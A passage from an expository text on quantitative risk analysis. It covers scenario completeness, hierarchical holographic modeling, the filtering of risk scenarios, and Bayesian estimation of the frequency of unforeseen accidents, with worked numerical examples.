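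### A leak of unknown size

An invented example shows how a coarse list of scenarios differs from an incomplete one. A pipe leaks 0.01 times a year on average. The size of a leak, z, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a leak of size z does 100z² units of damage. The analysts want to know how often a leak does at least 50 units of damage.

In this case they can calculate the exact answer. Damage reaches 50 when

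100z² ≥ 50, so z ≥ √0.5 ≈ 0.7071

The proportion of leaks at least that large is 1 − 0.7071 = 0.2929, so their frequency is 0.01 × 0.2929 = 0.00293 a year, or about once in 341 years.

Suppose the analysts have to use categories instead. They start with two of equal width, small leaks (0 to 0.5) and large leaks (0.5 to 1), each with a frequency of 0.005 a year. Large leaks do between 25 and 100 units of damage. If the analysts assign the whole category its lowest damage, no leak reaches 50 and the answer is 0. If they assign it the highest damage, every large leak reaches 50 and the answer is 0.005. The true frequency must lie between these two answers, and the analysts can narrow the range by using more categories.

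| Number of categories | Frequency using lowest damage | Frequency using highest damage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.0025 | 0.00375 |
| 100 | 0.0029 | 0.0030 |
| Exact answer | 0.00293 | 0.00293 |

All the uncertainty comes from the category that contains 0.7071. Every leak in a higher category does at least 50 units of damage, and every leak in a lower category does less. With n categories, the range is as wide as the frequency of a single category, 0.01/n, so the analysts can make it as narrow as they like by increasing n.

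The position of the boundaries matters as well as their number. Two categories would give the exact answer if the analysts put the boundary at 0.7071. But a different question, such as how often damage reaches 20 units, would need a different boundary, at about 0.447. The analysts cannot place either boundary without already knowing how damage depends on size.

The number of categories needed depends on the decision. *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* suggests using enough that the regulator's risk limit falls outside the calculated bounds on the risk. Suppose the regulator allows damage of 50 or more at most 0.004 times a year. With four categories, the bounds are 0.0025 and 0.005, so the analysts cannot tell whether the pipe meets the limit. With eight, the upper bound is 0.00375, so the pipe meets the limit and the analysts can stop adding categories.

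If the analysts had never considered that a leak could be larger than 0.75, their list would omit all such leaks, and the other categories would keep their frequencies.

| Categories left on the list | Frequency using lowest damage | Frequency using highest damage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of the 4 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 6 of the 8 | 0 | 0.00125 |
| 75 of the 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| Exact answer for the shortened list | 0.00043 | 0.00043 |

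None of these ranges contains the true frequency of 0.00293. As the analysts add categories, the range narrows towards 0.00043, about a seventh of the true frequency, and the result looks increasingly precise. Testing against the regulator's limit does not reveal the error either. If the limit were 0.002, the pipe should fail, but it would pass because the six remaining categories put the frequency at no more than 0.00125. The deleted leaks are a quarter of all leaks but account for 58 per cent of the expected damage, because damage rises with the square of the size.

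The analysts could still notice the omission if they had a separate count of all leaks. Maintenance records might show 0.01 leaks a year, while the frequencies on the list add up to only 0.0075. If the analysts assumed that the missing 0.0025 leaks a year all do more than 50 units of damage, their estimate would rise to 0.00293, which is exactly right here because every deleted leak does. But this check requires a very long record or very many similar pipes.

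A list can also mislead while covering every size of leak. Suppose that the wind blows towards nearby houses half the time, and that the damage is then 200z² instead of 100z². With the wind in that direction, any leak of size 0.5 or more does at least 50 units of damage. The true frequency becomes

(0.5 × 0.00293) + (0.5 × 0.005) ≈ 0.00396 a year

Analysts who have not thought about the wind will still get a range of 0.0025 to 0.00375 from eight size categories, which is too low. Their categories cover every leak, since every leak has a size whatever the wind is doing, but their figure for the highest damage in each category is correct only when the wind blows away from the houses. Using a hundred size categories would narrow the range but leave it wrong. If they split each category by wind direction, the range contains the true frequency again.

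### The dispute over a true set

In the leak example, anyone can compare a list with the exact answer, because the example specifies everything that can happen. The 2001 definition assumes that a real problem also has a full set of possible scenarios, even though nobody can write it out. In the 1981 paper, however, Kaplan and Garrick insisted that risk is relative to the observer. They objected even to the phrase "perceived risk", because it suggests that an absolute risk also exists, and they argued that an "absolute risk" is always somebody else's perceived risk. The 2001 assumption is in tension with this view, because a "true" set of scenarios sounds very much like part of an absolute risk.

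The two positions are compatible if the observer's knowledge affects the likelihoods of scenarios but not which scenarios are possible. For the man with the rattlesnake in his mailbox, "a snake bites him when he reaches inside" is a possible scenario whether or not he has thought of it. He and the people who know about the snake have the same scenario space but assign very different likelihoods to that part of it, so his risk still differs from theirs, as the 1981 paper says it should.

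This reading also makes it possible to defend the 1981 paper's claim that two rational people with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. The claim is doubtful if the risk is whatever table each person can think of. Two teams with the same drawings and records of the cooling tank could draw different trees and produce different tables without either team reasoning badly about its own. If both tables approximate the same set, the teams can disagree about the list while the risk, given their evidence, remains the same.

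The drawback is that the risk is no longer something a real person has in mind. The man assigned no likelihood to the snake because he had never considered it. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who describes probability theory as the reasoning of an "idealized being". Given only the man's evidence, such a being would include the snake and assign it a very small likelihood. This standard is coherent, but nobody meets it, and the man's own table is at best close to it.

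Values create a separate difficulty. *Risk and Vulnerability Analysis of Complex Systems* argues that objective or absolute risks do not exist, because what counts as a negative consequence depends on what somebody values. In an example it takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a tourist sees rain as bad and a farmer sees it as a blessing. A week of rain is possible for both of them, but it belongs only in the tourist's set of risk scenarios. The true set therefore cannot be a property of the weather, or of a power station, alone.

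Kaplan and his co-authors wrote "native to the problem", and a problem can include somebody's values. If the problem statement specifies the system, the period and the kinds of harm that count, the tourist and the farmer have different problems, each with its own set of scenarios. This is a reasonable answer, but it moves some of the disagreement from the list to the problem statement. The thesis describes a case, reported by Hatfield and Hipel in 2002, in which three parties each analysed the risk of the same underlying system. They didn't realise that they had each defined the system differently, and their arguments made no sense to one another. Garrick reports a similar mismatch between analysts and the public. The public may be thinking of every threat when the analysts have considered only one or a few.

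People who agree on the problem still need variables to describe it, and those variables determine which possibilities they can express. For Tosoni and colleagues, a scenario is a specific evolution of the features, events and processes that influence a repository, so the list of these factors determines the scenario space. Their illustrative list of 12 factors does not include people drilling into the site. Some combinations include a damaged canister and a release of radioactive material, but none includes drilling as the cause. An expert who estimates the probability of a damaged canister from the listed factors has no reason to allow for drilling, just as the analysts of the leak had no reason to allow for the wind.

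Tosoni and colleagues think that analysing every combination of the factors on the list is achievable with enough computing power, but that identifying every relevant factor is extremely ambitious. Some specialists consider such complete identification impossible.

The strongest argument against a true set of scenarios is that no description is ever final. People can always add detail, so the scenario space is infinite and nobody can reach a complete set of variables. The idea of a true set would fail if "true" meant "written in the one correct vocabulary".

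Any two partitions of the same space can be combined, so analysts who use different variables do not need to decide whose are correct. Suppose one analyst divides leaks by size into eight categories and another divides them by wind direction into two. Pairing every size with every wind direction gives 16 categories, a finer partition than either original. Combining lists can also reveal that an earlier one was wrong, as adding wind direction did for the list based on size alone. The true set is the one analysts would approach if they kept combining descriptions in this way, and it does not depend on the method any of them started with.

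A description is detailed enough for a particular question when further distinctions would not change the answer. Splitting the leaks by the colour of the pipe, for example, would double the number of categories without changing how often any level of damage occurs. The objection that there is no final description is therefore weak, since an assessment does not need one.

A more serious weakness is that the definition allows a list to be an "approximation" of the true set but provides no way to measure any shortfall. Combining lists adds only distinctions that somebody has already made, so a variable missing from every list will be missing from the combined one. Analysts can often bound the error from coarse categories, as with the ranges for the leak, but they have no comparable calculation for a variable that nobody has considered.

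Paté-Cornell, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, sets a more modest requirement, that an analysis be based on "a complete set of known failure scenarios (or rather classes of scenarios)". Because the set only has to cover known scenarios, analysts can check it against accident records, earlier studies and the opinions of specialists. But completeness is then relative to what is known, as risk is in the 1981 paper, so a complete set can still leave out a scenario the analysts don't know about, such as the snake in that paper.

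## Hierarchical holographic modeling as a description of success

Combining two analysts' lists of risks adds little if both noticed the same things. Hierarchical holographic modeling (HHM) makes this less likely by having people with different knowledge describe the same system from their own perspectives. The analysts then look for risks in every description. Kaplan later interpreted the resulting diagram as a picture of the success scenario, S₀, and concluded that the risks derived from it form a complete set.

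### One system, several descriptions

Yacov Haimes, a systems engineer, introduced HHM in 1981 as the start of a mathematical theory for modelling very large systems, and discussed energy and water resources as possible applications. He argued that such systems serve many users, whose objectives may conflict and often have no common unit of measurement. Modellers had represented only the aspects they could measure on one scale, and left the broader questions to rules of thumb or even subconscious judgement. Haimes (2004), in *Ensuring Robust Military Operations and Combating Terrorism Using Accident Precursor Concepts*, quotes his original conclusion that documenting all of a system's parts, objectives, constraints and social aspects is "quite impossible with a single model".

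The name refers to holography, a photographic technique that gives a many-sided view of an object. The method is hierarchical because analysts divide each perspective into broad head-topics, and each head-topic into subtopics.

HHM began as a way of modelling systems and was only later used to find risks. Thadathil (1983), in a dissertation on its mathematics, explains that existing optimisation methods mostly suited systems run by one planning group, whereas some systems are run by several, with distinct and overlapping goals. Haimes, Schooff and Chittister (1997), in *A Holistic Management Framework for Software Acquisition*, applied HHM to US government software purchases, where the user wants good software quickly and the contractor wants a profit. Each perspective could have its own kind of model, such as a decision tree for the purchasing process, a probability distribution for the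 cost and a fault tree for reliability. Analysts could solve each model separately, but somebody still had to reconcile the answers.

Analysts can use the diagram to look for risks without solving any of these models. In *Hierarchical holographic modeling for risk identification in complex systems*, Haimes, Lambert and colleagues used such a diagram to study the purchase of a large database system. They valued it as an efficient way to examine how well the analysts and programme managers understood the risks, and where that understanding had gaps.

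The table below shows part of an HHM that Haimes published for cyberattacks on the computers that control a city's water supply.

| Head-topic | Some of its subtopics |
|---|---|
| Function | Gathering, transmitting, distributing |
| Hardware | Master terminal, modems, telephone lines, alarms, sensors |
| Software | Controlling, communication |
| Human | Employees, attackers |
| Tools | User commands, scripts, toolkits, data traps |
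| Access | Weaknesses in design, implementation or configuration; unauthorised use; unauthorised access |
| Geography | International, national, local, internal |
| Time | Today, under 5 years, 5 to 10 years, 10 years or more |

Suppose a disgruntled employee, the attacker the utility's managers feared most, dials into the system from home and types commands that shut down the pumps. This attack belongs under all eight head-topics, since it involves distribution, a modem, the control software, an employee, user commands, unauthorised use, a local attacker and the present day. The head-topics are therefore eight questions to ask about any attack rather than eight kinds of attack. The full diagram has nine hardware subtopics and six tools, so choosing one subtopic from each head-topic gives 3 × 9 × 2 × 2 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 51,840 combinations. Nobody will examine them all, but each topic can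 prompt someone to think of an attack.

Haimes (2006), in *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*, reports an exercise that gives some evidence of how much a change of perspective adds. About 60 experts formed four teams, and each team drew its own HHM for control systems of this kind. One team played the attackers, and the other three consisted of operators and owners, developers and vendors, and representatives of government and industry associations. The teams' subtopics overlapped by less than 10 per cent.

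This reinforces the case for using several perspectives, as Haimes concludes. But it also suggests that each team missed most of what the others found, so there is little reason to think that a fifth team, such as maintenance contractors, would have found nothing new. The figure may exaggerate the differences, because it counts shared topics, not shared scenarios. A team that wrote "stolen passwords" and one that wrote "authentication" could have had the same break-in in mind.

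### Kaplan's reading of the boxes

Kaplan's interpretation appears in a conference chapter, *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling (HHM) into the Theory of Scenario Structuring* (2001), which has almost the same title as the article that revised the definition of risk. The argument has four steps:

1. The HHM diagram depicts the success scenario, S₀.
2. Each box stands for one or more actions or results without which the operation would not count as a success.
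3. The same box can therefore represent all the scenarios in which at least one of those actions or results does not occur.
4. The union of these sets, meaning every scenario that belongs to at least one of them, is a complete set of risk scenarios.

On this reading, HHM is another method for finding departures from S₀, alongside FMEA, HAZOP and anticipatory failure determination.

Reading a hierarchical holographic model (HHM) as a description of success works well when its topics are tasks. Malinowski, Beling and colleagues drew an HHM for an American factory's packaging line in *System Interdependency Modeling in the Design of Prognostic and Health Management Systems*. Its eight head-topics are storing the product, transporting it, bagging it, sealing the bags, transporting the bags, flattening them, stacking them on a pallet and preparing the pallet for delivery. They redefined each head-topic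 as a risk scenario in which the process does not occur. For example, "sealing bags" becomes "the bags are not sealed".

Other topics are harder to convert. In the water utility's diagram, "distributing" is something that must happen, but "attackers", "data traps" and "international" are not. An analyst who rewrites "attackers" as a requirement has to decide whether to require that no attacker enters the network or that no attacker takes control of the pumps. These are different definitions of success, and the diagram does not determine which is right.

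Haimes also works in the opposite direction, from risks to the success scenario. He describes how the developers of a military HHM began by asking what could go wrong, and argues that because such a diagram includes nearly all possible risk scenarios, it can also be seen as a conception of success. A description of success obtained this way lacks any requirements that only overlooked risks would have produced. Haimes claims less than Kaplan here. He calls the decomposition of the system complete, citing the 2001 article, but says only that HHM identifies "nearly all" the risks.

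### When the union is complete

Set algebra shows what Kaplan's fourth step requires. Let W be the set of all courses of events that the people responsible would accept as a success. Let Bᵢ be the set of courses in which the requirement in box i is met, and Fᵢ the set of courses in which it is not. If success means meeting every requirement, then W is the intersection of the boxes, meaning the courses that belong to all of them:

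W = B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ Bₙ

A course of events falls outside this intersection exactly when it violates at least one requirement. The set of all failures, F, is therefore

F = F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₙ

This is one of De Morgan's laws, and it gives Kaplan his complete set. But the equation for W combines two conditions, which do different work:

- **Each box is necessary for success.** Every course in W lies in every Bᵢ. The union then contains no false alarms, because violating any requirement really is a failure.
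- **The boxes are jointly sufficient for success.** Every course that lies in all the Bᵢ is also in W. The union then omits nothing, because any failure must violate at least one requirement.

The scenario list's completeness depends entirely on whether the boxes are jointly sufficient. If they are not, the list omits the scenarios in which every requirement is met but the outcome is still unacceptable.

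The eight head-topics for the packaging line leave out one such scenario. Workers put empty pallets into the stacking robot's workspace, and a light curtain signals to the robot which side is clear. If the robot injures a worker without stopping work, all eight processes still occur and every bag reaches its pallet. Few managers would call that a success, but the injury also falls outside the manufacturer's stated objectives, which were to maximise production and to minimise the risk of a shutdown or delay.

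Kaplan could reply that success simply means satisfying all of his boxes, since they are part of its definition. The boxes are then jointly sufficient by definition, and the union is complete. But the injury no longer counts as a failure, so the list is complete only because the diagram now determines what counts as harm. Analysts can test a diagram against what people care about by asking whether every box could be satisfied and the result still be unacceptable. Any such case reveals a missing requirement, but analysts may fail to think of one that exists.

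The same condition applies at every level of the diagram. To illustrate the hierarchy, Haimes divides "water supply systems" into tanks, pumps and pipes. During a power cut, water can stop flowing even though all three are in working order. If the analysts keep "the water supply works" as a requirement, the union includes the power cut, but nothing below that box would lead them to it. If they derive scenarios only from the bottom row, they miss the power cut.

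A diagram can also be complete without being informative. Every cyberattack on the water utility comes from abroad, from elsewhere in the country, from nearby or from inside the organisation. If the analysts turn each of these four geographical subtopics into a requirement that no attack comes from that place, the four boxes alone cover every possible attack. They don't show how an attacker would get in, which the other head-topics cover. The analysts may therefore need only a small part of the diagram to prove that the union is complete, though they need the rest to find anything useful.

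It also matters whether each requirement is necessary for success, especially in systems with backups. Suppose a plant needs only one of two cooling pumps, which fail independently with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. If the analysts make each pump a separate box, the probability that at least one requirement fails is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145. The plant loses cooling only if both pumps fail, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, 29 times lower. Kaplan's reading can accommodate this, because losing one pump is a departure from S₀ with a harmless end state. But if the analysts treat every unmet requirement as an accident, they will greatly overstate the risk.

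### Overlapping boxes

Even if the boxes are jointly sufficient, their failure sets usually overlap. On the packaging line, the sealing machine, conveyor, flattener and stacking robot each have to sense the bags, and the plant's engineers reported that dirt often blocked the optical sensors. If dirt disabled all four sensors, this one scenario would appear under four head-topics.

A second perspective adds more overlap. Malinowski and colleagues also drew an HHM of the line's physical components. It includes the heat sealer, and the process diagram includes heat-sealing the bag, so a broken heat sealer belongs to both. The component diagram also has boxes for the bags, the pallets and the packaging material, so it could lead an analyst to a batch of defective pallets more directly than the process diagram. But Malinowski and colleagues derived their risk scenarios from the process diagram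 alone, so the component diagram added nothing directly to the list.

The failure sets therefore cover the scenario space but do not partition it, and analysts who add up their probabilities will count some scenarios more than once. Suppose that, on any given day, bagging fails with probability 0.10, sealing with probability 0.05 and stacking with probability 0.05, and that the failures are independent. These probabilities add up to 0.20, but the probability that at least one process fails is 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), or about 0.188.

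The difference is small here because joint failures are rare, but it grows with the number of boxes. For 60 independent boxes, each with a failure probability of 0.05, the sum is 3, but a probability cannot exceed 1. The probability that at least one box fails is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.95.

Independence is also doubtful when one patch of dirt can disable several machines. If sealing and stacking failed only on days when bagging also failed, the probability of at least one failure would be 0.10. If no two processes ever failed on the same day, it would be 0.20. Without knowing how the failures are related, the analysts can say only that the probability lies between these two figures.

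The analysts can turn the cover into a partition by ordering the boxes and assigning each scenario to the first failing box on the list.

| Category | Probability |
|---|---|
| Bagging fails | 0.10 |
| Bagging works, sealing fails | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Bagging and sealing work, stacking fails | 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.04275 |
| At least one process fails | 0.18775 |

These categories are disjoint, so their probabilities can be added. The order in which the analysts consider the processes affects the individual rows but not the total. If they start with stacking and finish with bagging, the bagging row falls from 0.10 to 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.09025, because days on which bagging fails along with another process now belong to an earlier row. A manager who used each row to measure how much trouble a process causes would get a different answer from each ordering.

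Ordering also puts very different days in the same row. "Bagging fails" includes both days when only bagging fails and days when the whole line breaks down, so the damage within that row varies widely. Giving every combination of failures its own row would separate them, but the number of rows would rise from n to 2ⁿ − 1, which is seven for three boxes and more than a billion billion for 60. Neither approach adds scenarios to the union, so the injured worker is still missing.

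### Filtering hundreds of scenarios

A large HHM can produce hundreds of scenarios, too many to analyse in detail. *Risk Filtering, Ranking, and Management Framework Using Hierarchical Holographic Modeling* (Haimes, Kaplan and Lambert, 2002) proposes eight phases for reducing the list and acting on it.

| Phase | What the analysts do |
|---|---|
| I. Scenario identification | Draw an HHM that describes the success scenario |
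| II. Scenario filtering | Keep the scenarios that fall within the current user's responsibilities and interests |
| III. Two-criteria filtering | Rank the scenarios by likelihood and consequence |
| IV. Multi-criteria evaluation | Rate how easily each scenario could defeat the system's defences |
| V. Quantitative ranking | Continue filtering, using more precise scales |
| VI. Risk management | Identify what could be done and estimate the costs, benefits and risk reduction |
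| VII. Safeguarding against missing critical items | Test the chosen measures against the scenarios removed in phases II to V |
| VIII. Operational feedback | Use experience to improve the earlier filtering and decisions |

Haimes describes a study for the US Army in which his group applied the framework to what the American military called "operations other than war", such as peacekeeping and humanitarian relief. Kosovo was the test case. The group built four HHMs, covering the host country, what the United States could offer, allies and relief organisations, and the objectives of the people who would use the results. They based the host-country HHM on military doctrine, brainstorming and four earlier operations, and its topics ranged from the strength of the armed forces to the health-care system.

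Haimes says that the four filtering phases let decision-makers reduce the 265 subtopics to the 5 to 15 most critical. At least 94 per cent therefore drop out before anybody chooses a measure.

Filtering can distort a risk assessment even if every removed scenario is minor. Suppose that 15 scenarios remain, each with 20 units of risk, and that the 250 removed scenarios have one unit each. The short list then contains 300 units and leaves out 250, or 45 per cent of the total. Lewis and colleagues would still have called the omission insignificant, because including it would not double the estimate, but a decision-maker comparing two operations might disagree.

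Phase II has a different weakness, which is that it can miss scenarios that concern more than one user. A medical officer can reasonably set aside scenarios about electricity, and an engineer can do the same with scenarios about disease. But if a hospital loses power and its vaccines spoil, each may assume that the scenario belongs to the other, so it could be missing from both lists even if each list is right for its user.

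The order of the filters also matters, as the packaging line shows. Malinowski and colleagues first set aside the storage process because they judged the other seven more critical. They then removed subtopics about people and the operating environment, which left eight machine failures. They rated these by likelihood and impact and kept three, involving the bagging machine, the flattener and the stacking robot. They rated only these three on the 11 detailed criteria, which include whether a failure is hard to detect and whether it spreads to other systems. A failure that looked minor on its own but was hard to detect could therefore have been dropped before anyone considered detection. Failure of the backup pump in the cooling tank is an example of this kind, since it does no harm until the main pump stops.

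The bagging machine was eliminated next because its only high rating came from the human part of the process. Of the remaining two machines, the stacking robot had the higher ratings, and Malinowski and colleagues recommended installing equipment that predicts breakdowns there first. Such equipment cannot prevent most human errors, so it made sense to exclude those errors when choosing where to install it. But Malinowski and colleagues also say they are confident that monitoring the robot would do the most to increase production and reduce the risk of a shutdown or delay. The filtering supports a narrower conclusion, about machines whose breakdowns the equipment could predict. The plant's engineers had said that handling heavy bags could slow the workers down, but the rule excluding human risks removed this problem without anyone estimating its size.

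Haimes and colleagues call filtering "a precursor to, rather than a substitute for," considering all the risk scenarios. On this view, filtering determines what the analysts study first, and the full list of scenarios has to remain available for them to return to.

Phase VII puts this into practice. It could have helped with the cooling tank, where the interlock that protected the jacket also blocked the backup when the main pump ran slowly. Testing the interlock against the removed scenarios would have revealed this conflict, but only if the analysts had listed the slow pump in phase I before filtering it out as unlikely.

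## The category for scenarios nobody has thought of

Analysts can test a new safeguard against the scenarios they filtered out, but not against scenarios that nobody wrote down. In 1981 Kaplan and Garrick proposed accounting for these by adding one more entry, s_(N+1), to a list of N scenarios. This "other" category contains, by definition, every scenario that the first N leave out, which makes the extended list "logically complete".

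Kaplan and Garrick concede that this looks like a trick. A row labelled "other" would not have helped anyone find the slow pump that defeated the tank's interlock. But they argue that the row changes the question. The critic of the Reactor Safety Study asked about the things nobody had thought of, and it is hard to offer more than reassurance in reply. Kaplan and Garrick instead ask what probability to assign to the residual category, and propose to look for evidence, as analysts do for any other probability. They always have one piece of evidence, which is that no scenario in the category has happened yet. If one had, the analysts would have listed it.

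### Zero events in 1,000 system-years

Kaplan and Garrick describe the method without choosing a starting assumption or calculating a result, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a hundred plants like the cooling tank have each run for ten years, a total of 1,000 system-years, and nothing outside the list has happened at any of them. Let φ be the frequency, per system-year, of events in the residual category. Nobody knows φ, so the analysts express what they know as a probability curve over its possible values. The 1981 paper's fuller definition of risk replaces the single probability in every triplet with a curve of this kind, which shows how sure the analysts are of each frequency.

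Bayes' theorem revises the curve in the light of the record, E:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

The prior, p(φ), is the curve before the analysts look at the record. The likelihood, p(E | φ), is the probability of that record if the true frequency is φ. Dividing by p(E) makes the probabilities in the revised curve, called the posterior, add up to one. If unlisted events happen at random and at a constant frequency, the probability of seeing none in T system-years is e^(−φT).

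For 1,000 system-years, that probability is 0.90 if φ is 0.0001, 0.37 if φ is 0.001 and 0.007 if φ is 0.005. A record without surprises is therefore strong evidence against a frequency of 0.005, but almost no evidence against 0.0001 or lower. In that lower range, the analysts must rely almost entirely on their prior.

Two priors are common when people want to assume as little as possible. Under the uniform prior, φ is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.002. However, a uniform prior over frequencies is not uniform over the average time between events, so two analysts can get different answers if each applies a uniform prior to a different one of these quantities. The second, the Jeffreys prior, comes from a rule devised by the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, which gives consistent answers on every scale. For events at a constant frequency, the prior is proportional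 to 1/√φ. It favours low frequencies, with about 2.4 times as much probability between 0 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.002.

| Prior | Mean frequency per year | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 (once in 2,000 years) | 0.0019 |
| Uniform | 0.001 (once in 1,000 years) | 0.0030 |

The analysts are 95 per cent sure that the frequency is no higher than the bound. With the uniform prior, the bound is the value of φ at which e^(−1,000φ) equals 0.05.

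Both means come from the same formula, (k + a)/T, where k is the number of events in the record and a is 0.5 for the Jeffreys prior and 1 for the uniform prior. The prior in effect adds half an event or one event to the record. If 100 events had happened, the means would be 0.1005 and 0.101, so the addition would hardly matter. With no events, a is the whole numerator, and the uniform prior gives a mean twice as large as the Jeffreys prior does.

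Other priors can change the answer more. Some analysts would spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, so that φ is as likely to lie between 0.0001 and 0.001 as between 0.001 and 0.01. With zero events, this prior gives no usable answer unless the analysts also set a lowest possible frequency. The record gives no basis for choosing between a limit of one in a million and one in a billion, but the mean is about 0.00016 a year with the first and about 0.00008 with the second.

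For an ordinary scenario, such as a turbine shutting down unexpectedly, Kaplan and Garrick would include in the prior general knowledge of how engineers design, build and operate such turbines, along with the experience of similar plants. Analysts cannot study the design of an unknown accident to estimate how often it will happen, as they can with a turbine. They therefore have the least to base a prior on in the category for unknown scenarios, where the prior matters most.

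### A count that can never rise

The count of zero is also suspect. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the count is zero at every plant because analysts would have added to the list any scenario that had occurred. They offer this as a reason to trust the evidence, but it means the count would have been zero whatever had happened.

Suppose the hundred plants had ten accidents that nobody foresaw, and the analysts added a new row to the list after each one. At the end of the 1,000 system-years, the residual category would still have a count of zero, and the Jeffreys prior would still give a mean of 0.0005 per system-year, although unforeseen accidents had occurred at a rate of 0.01 per system-year.

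If the analysts move every surprise to the list, the probability of a zero count is 1 for every value of the frequency φ, not e^(−φT). Because this likelihood is the same for every φ, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior equal to the prior, and the zero count provides no information about φ.

Kaplan and Garrick could correctly reply that the category changes each time the analysts move a scenario out of it, and that the remaining scenarios have not happened in 1,000 system-years. But the analysts used that same record to decide which scenarios remain. If there were 100 unlisted scenarios, each with a frequency of 0.001 a year, about 63 would happen at least once in 1,000 system-years and move to the list. The other 37 would have a combined frequency of 0.037 a year, more than 70 times the Jeffreys estimate.

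One repair is for the analysts to keep the list they had at the start and count every later event that was not on it. The relabelling rule would have erased these events from the count. One such event in 1,000 system-years triples the Jeffreys mean, from 0.0005 to 1.5/1,000 = 0.0015, and doubles the uniform mean, from 0.001 to 0.002. With the Jeffreys prior, a single unlisted event therefore changes the estimate more than the choice between the two priors does.

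With a frozen list, 0.0015 is the frequency of everything outside the old list, including the scenario that the analysts have since added. The scenarios still unlisted today have a lower combined frequency. Broad entries can also make it hard to decide whether an event was on the old list. The draft of the Reactor Safety Study had considered large electrical fires, but only qualitatively, so one reviewer could count the Browns Ferry fire as a surprise and another could say that it was already listed.

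### No consequence and no common cause

The triplet for the residual category includes a consequence, x_(N+1), as well as a likelihood, but Kaplan and Garrick give no way of finding that consequence. At a frequency of 0.0005 a year, an accident that kills one person adds 0.0005 expected deaths a year, and one that kills 10,000 adds five. Their most general definition allows a joint probability curve over frequency and damage, so analysts can at least record how uncertain they are. But the residual category has no past accidents whose damage they could use to draw the curve.

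Analysts can reduce this problem by giving each known end state its own residual category. For the tank, they can estimate the consequence of "vapour escapes by a route not on the list", because the vapour is toxic whatever route it takes. Rasmussen's team similarly argued that any large release, foreseen or not, would require the fuel to melt. These categories still leave out harms nobody has considered, such as a burst jacket if the team has thought only about vapour.

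The scenarios in the category also have no mechanism in common. Breaks in different pipes follow the same physics, so an engineer can adjust their frequency for a plant with thicker pipes. The unlisted scenarios at a chemical plant, by contrast, might include a closed valve, a false belief about a catalyst and a timer a manager installed to save electricity. The arithmetic still works for one unchanging group of plants, because the frequencies of independent events add up to a single total. But nobody knows how to adjust that total for a plant with different equipment or staff.

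Even at one plant, the future may not resemble the past. Before the explosion at Moerdijk, Shell had good evidence that ethylbenzene did not react with the original catalyst, but that evidence did not apply to the new one. If only 200 of the 1,000 system-years come from plants that operate as the next one will, the Jeffreys mean rises from 0.0005 to 0.0025. Deciding how many years to count requires judging which changes matter, and an unlisted scenario may depend on a change that nobody considers important.

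### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science met a similar problem when they applied Bayes' theorem to scientific theories. To work out how probable a theory is given some evidence, a scientist has to consider how well every rival would explain that evidence, including rivals that nobody has proposed. The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony discussed these unproposed rivals together as the "catch-all" hypothesis, which states that none of the proposed theories is true.

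The statistician George Barnard had already raised the difficulty with Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted online as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). Probabilities add up to one only if they cover all the possibilities, and Barnard denied that anyone can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain a set of data.

A catch-all hypothesis makes the probabilities add up to one, but it also needs a likelihood. Wesley Salmon, a philosopher sympathetic to Bayesian methods, argued that nobody can calculate it, because the probability of the evidence under an unknown theory depends on what the theory is. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, he also rejects the older view that a theory gains support whenever a prediction deduced from it comes true, calling it "grossly inadequate" as an account of scientific confirmation.

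An investigation at the tank shows how much the missing likelihood matters. Vapour has escaped, and the investigators think the main pump broke down (probability 0.6), somebody closed a valve (0.3) or something else happened (0.1). They then learn that the water flow fell slowly over an hour. They judge that this would happen in 20 per cent of pump breakdowns but only 5 per cent of valve closures, because operators usually close valves quickly. Let c be the unknown probability of a slow fall if something else happened. The probability of "something else" is now

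0.1c / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1c) = 0.1c / (0.135 + 0.1c)

The investigators can rule out the catch-all if c is 0, but if c is 1, its probability rises to 0.43, four times what it was before. They have no way to calculate c, so they cannot tell whether the evidence makes an unknown cause more or less probable.

Salmon's solution was to compare the proposed theories only with one another. After the new evidence, a pump breakdown is eight times as probable as a closed valve (0.12 / 0.015), whatever the value of c. This ratio may be all a scientist needs to choose between two theories, but a regulator cannot use it to work out how often vapour will escape, because the total includes escapes from unlisted causes.

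Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, keep the catch-all in the calculation. Their "open-minded Bayesianism" represents it with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one, so the investigators would report the whole range from 0 to 0.43. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, a rule separate from Bayes' theorem divides the old catch-all into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios between the older hypotheses the same. If the investigators had thought of the interlock before they knew about the water flow, they might have given it 0.04 of the catch-all's 0.1. The pump and the valve would have stayed at 0.6 and 0.3, leaving 0.06 for unknown causes.

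The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example of the same arrangement, in which a newly discovered disease becomes an explicit hypothesis about the cause of a patient's symptoms. In a risk assessment, however, a surprise takes one scenario out of the catch-all but is also evidence that the catch-all was larger than the analysts had thought. The rule for dividing the catch-all deals only with the removal.

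Kaplan and Garrick avoid Salmon's problem, but only when the evidence is a count of unlisted accidents. They do not need to know what an unlisted accident would look like, because their hypothesis is only that such accidents happen with frequency φ. If the list is frozen and the frequency is constant, the probability of seeing none in T system-years is e^(−φT). If an inspector instead finds that operators often ignore the written procedures, the plant is probably more exposed to unlisted accidents than it seemed, but the analysts cannot use the formula to calculate how much more.

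### Counting the types seen once

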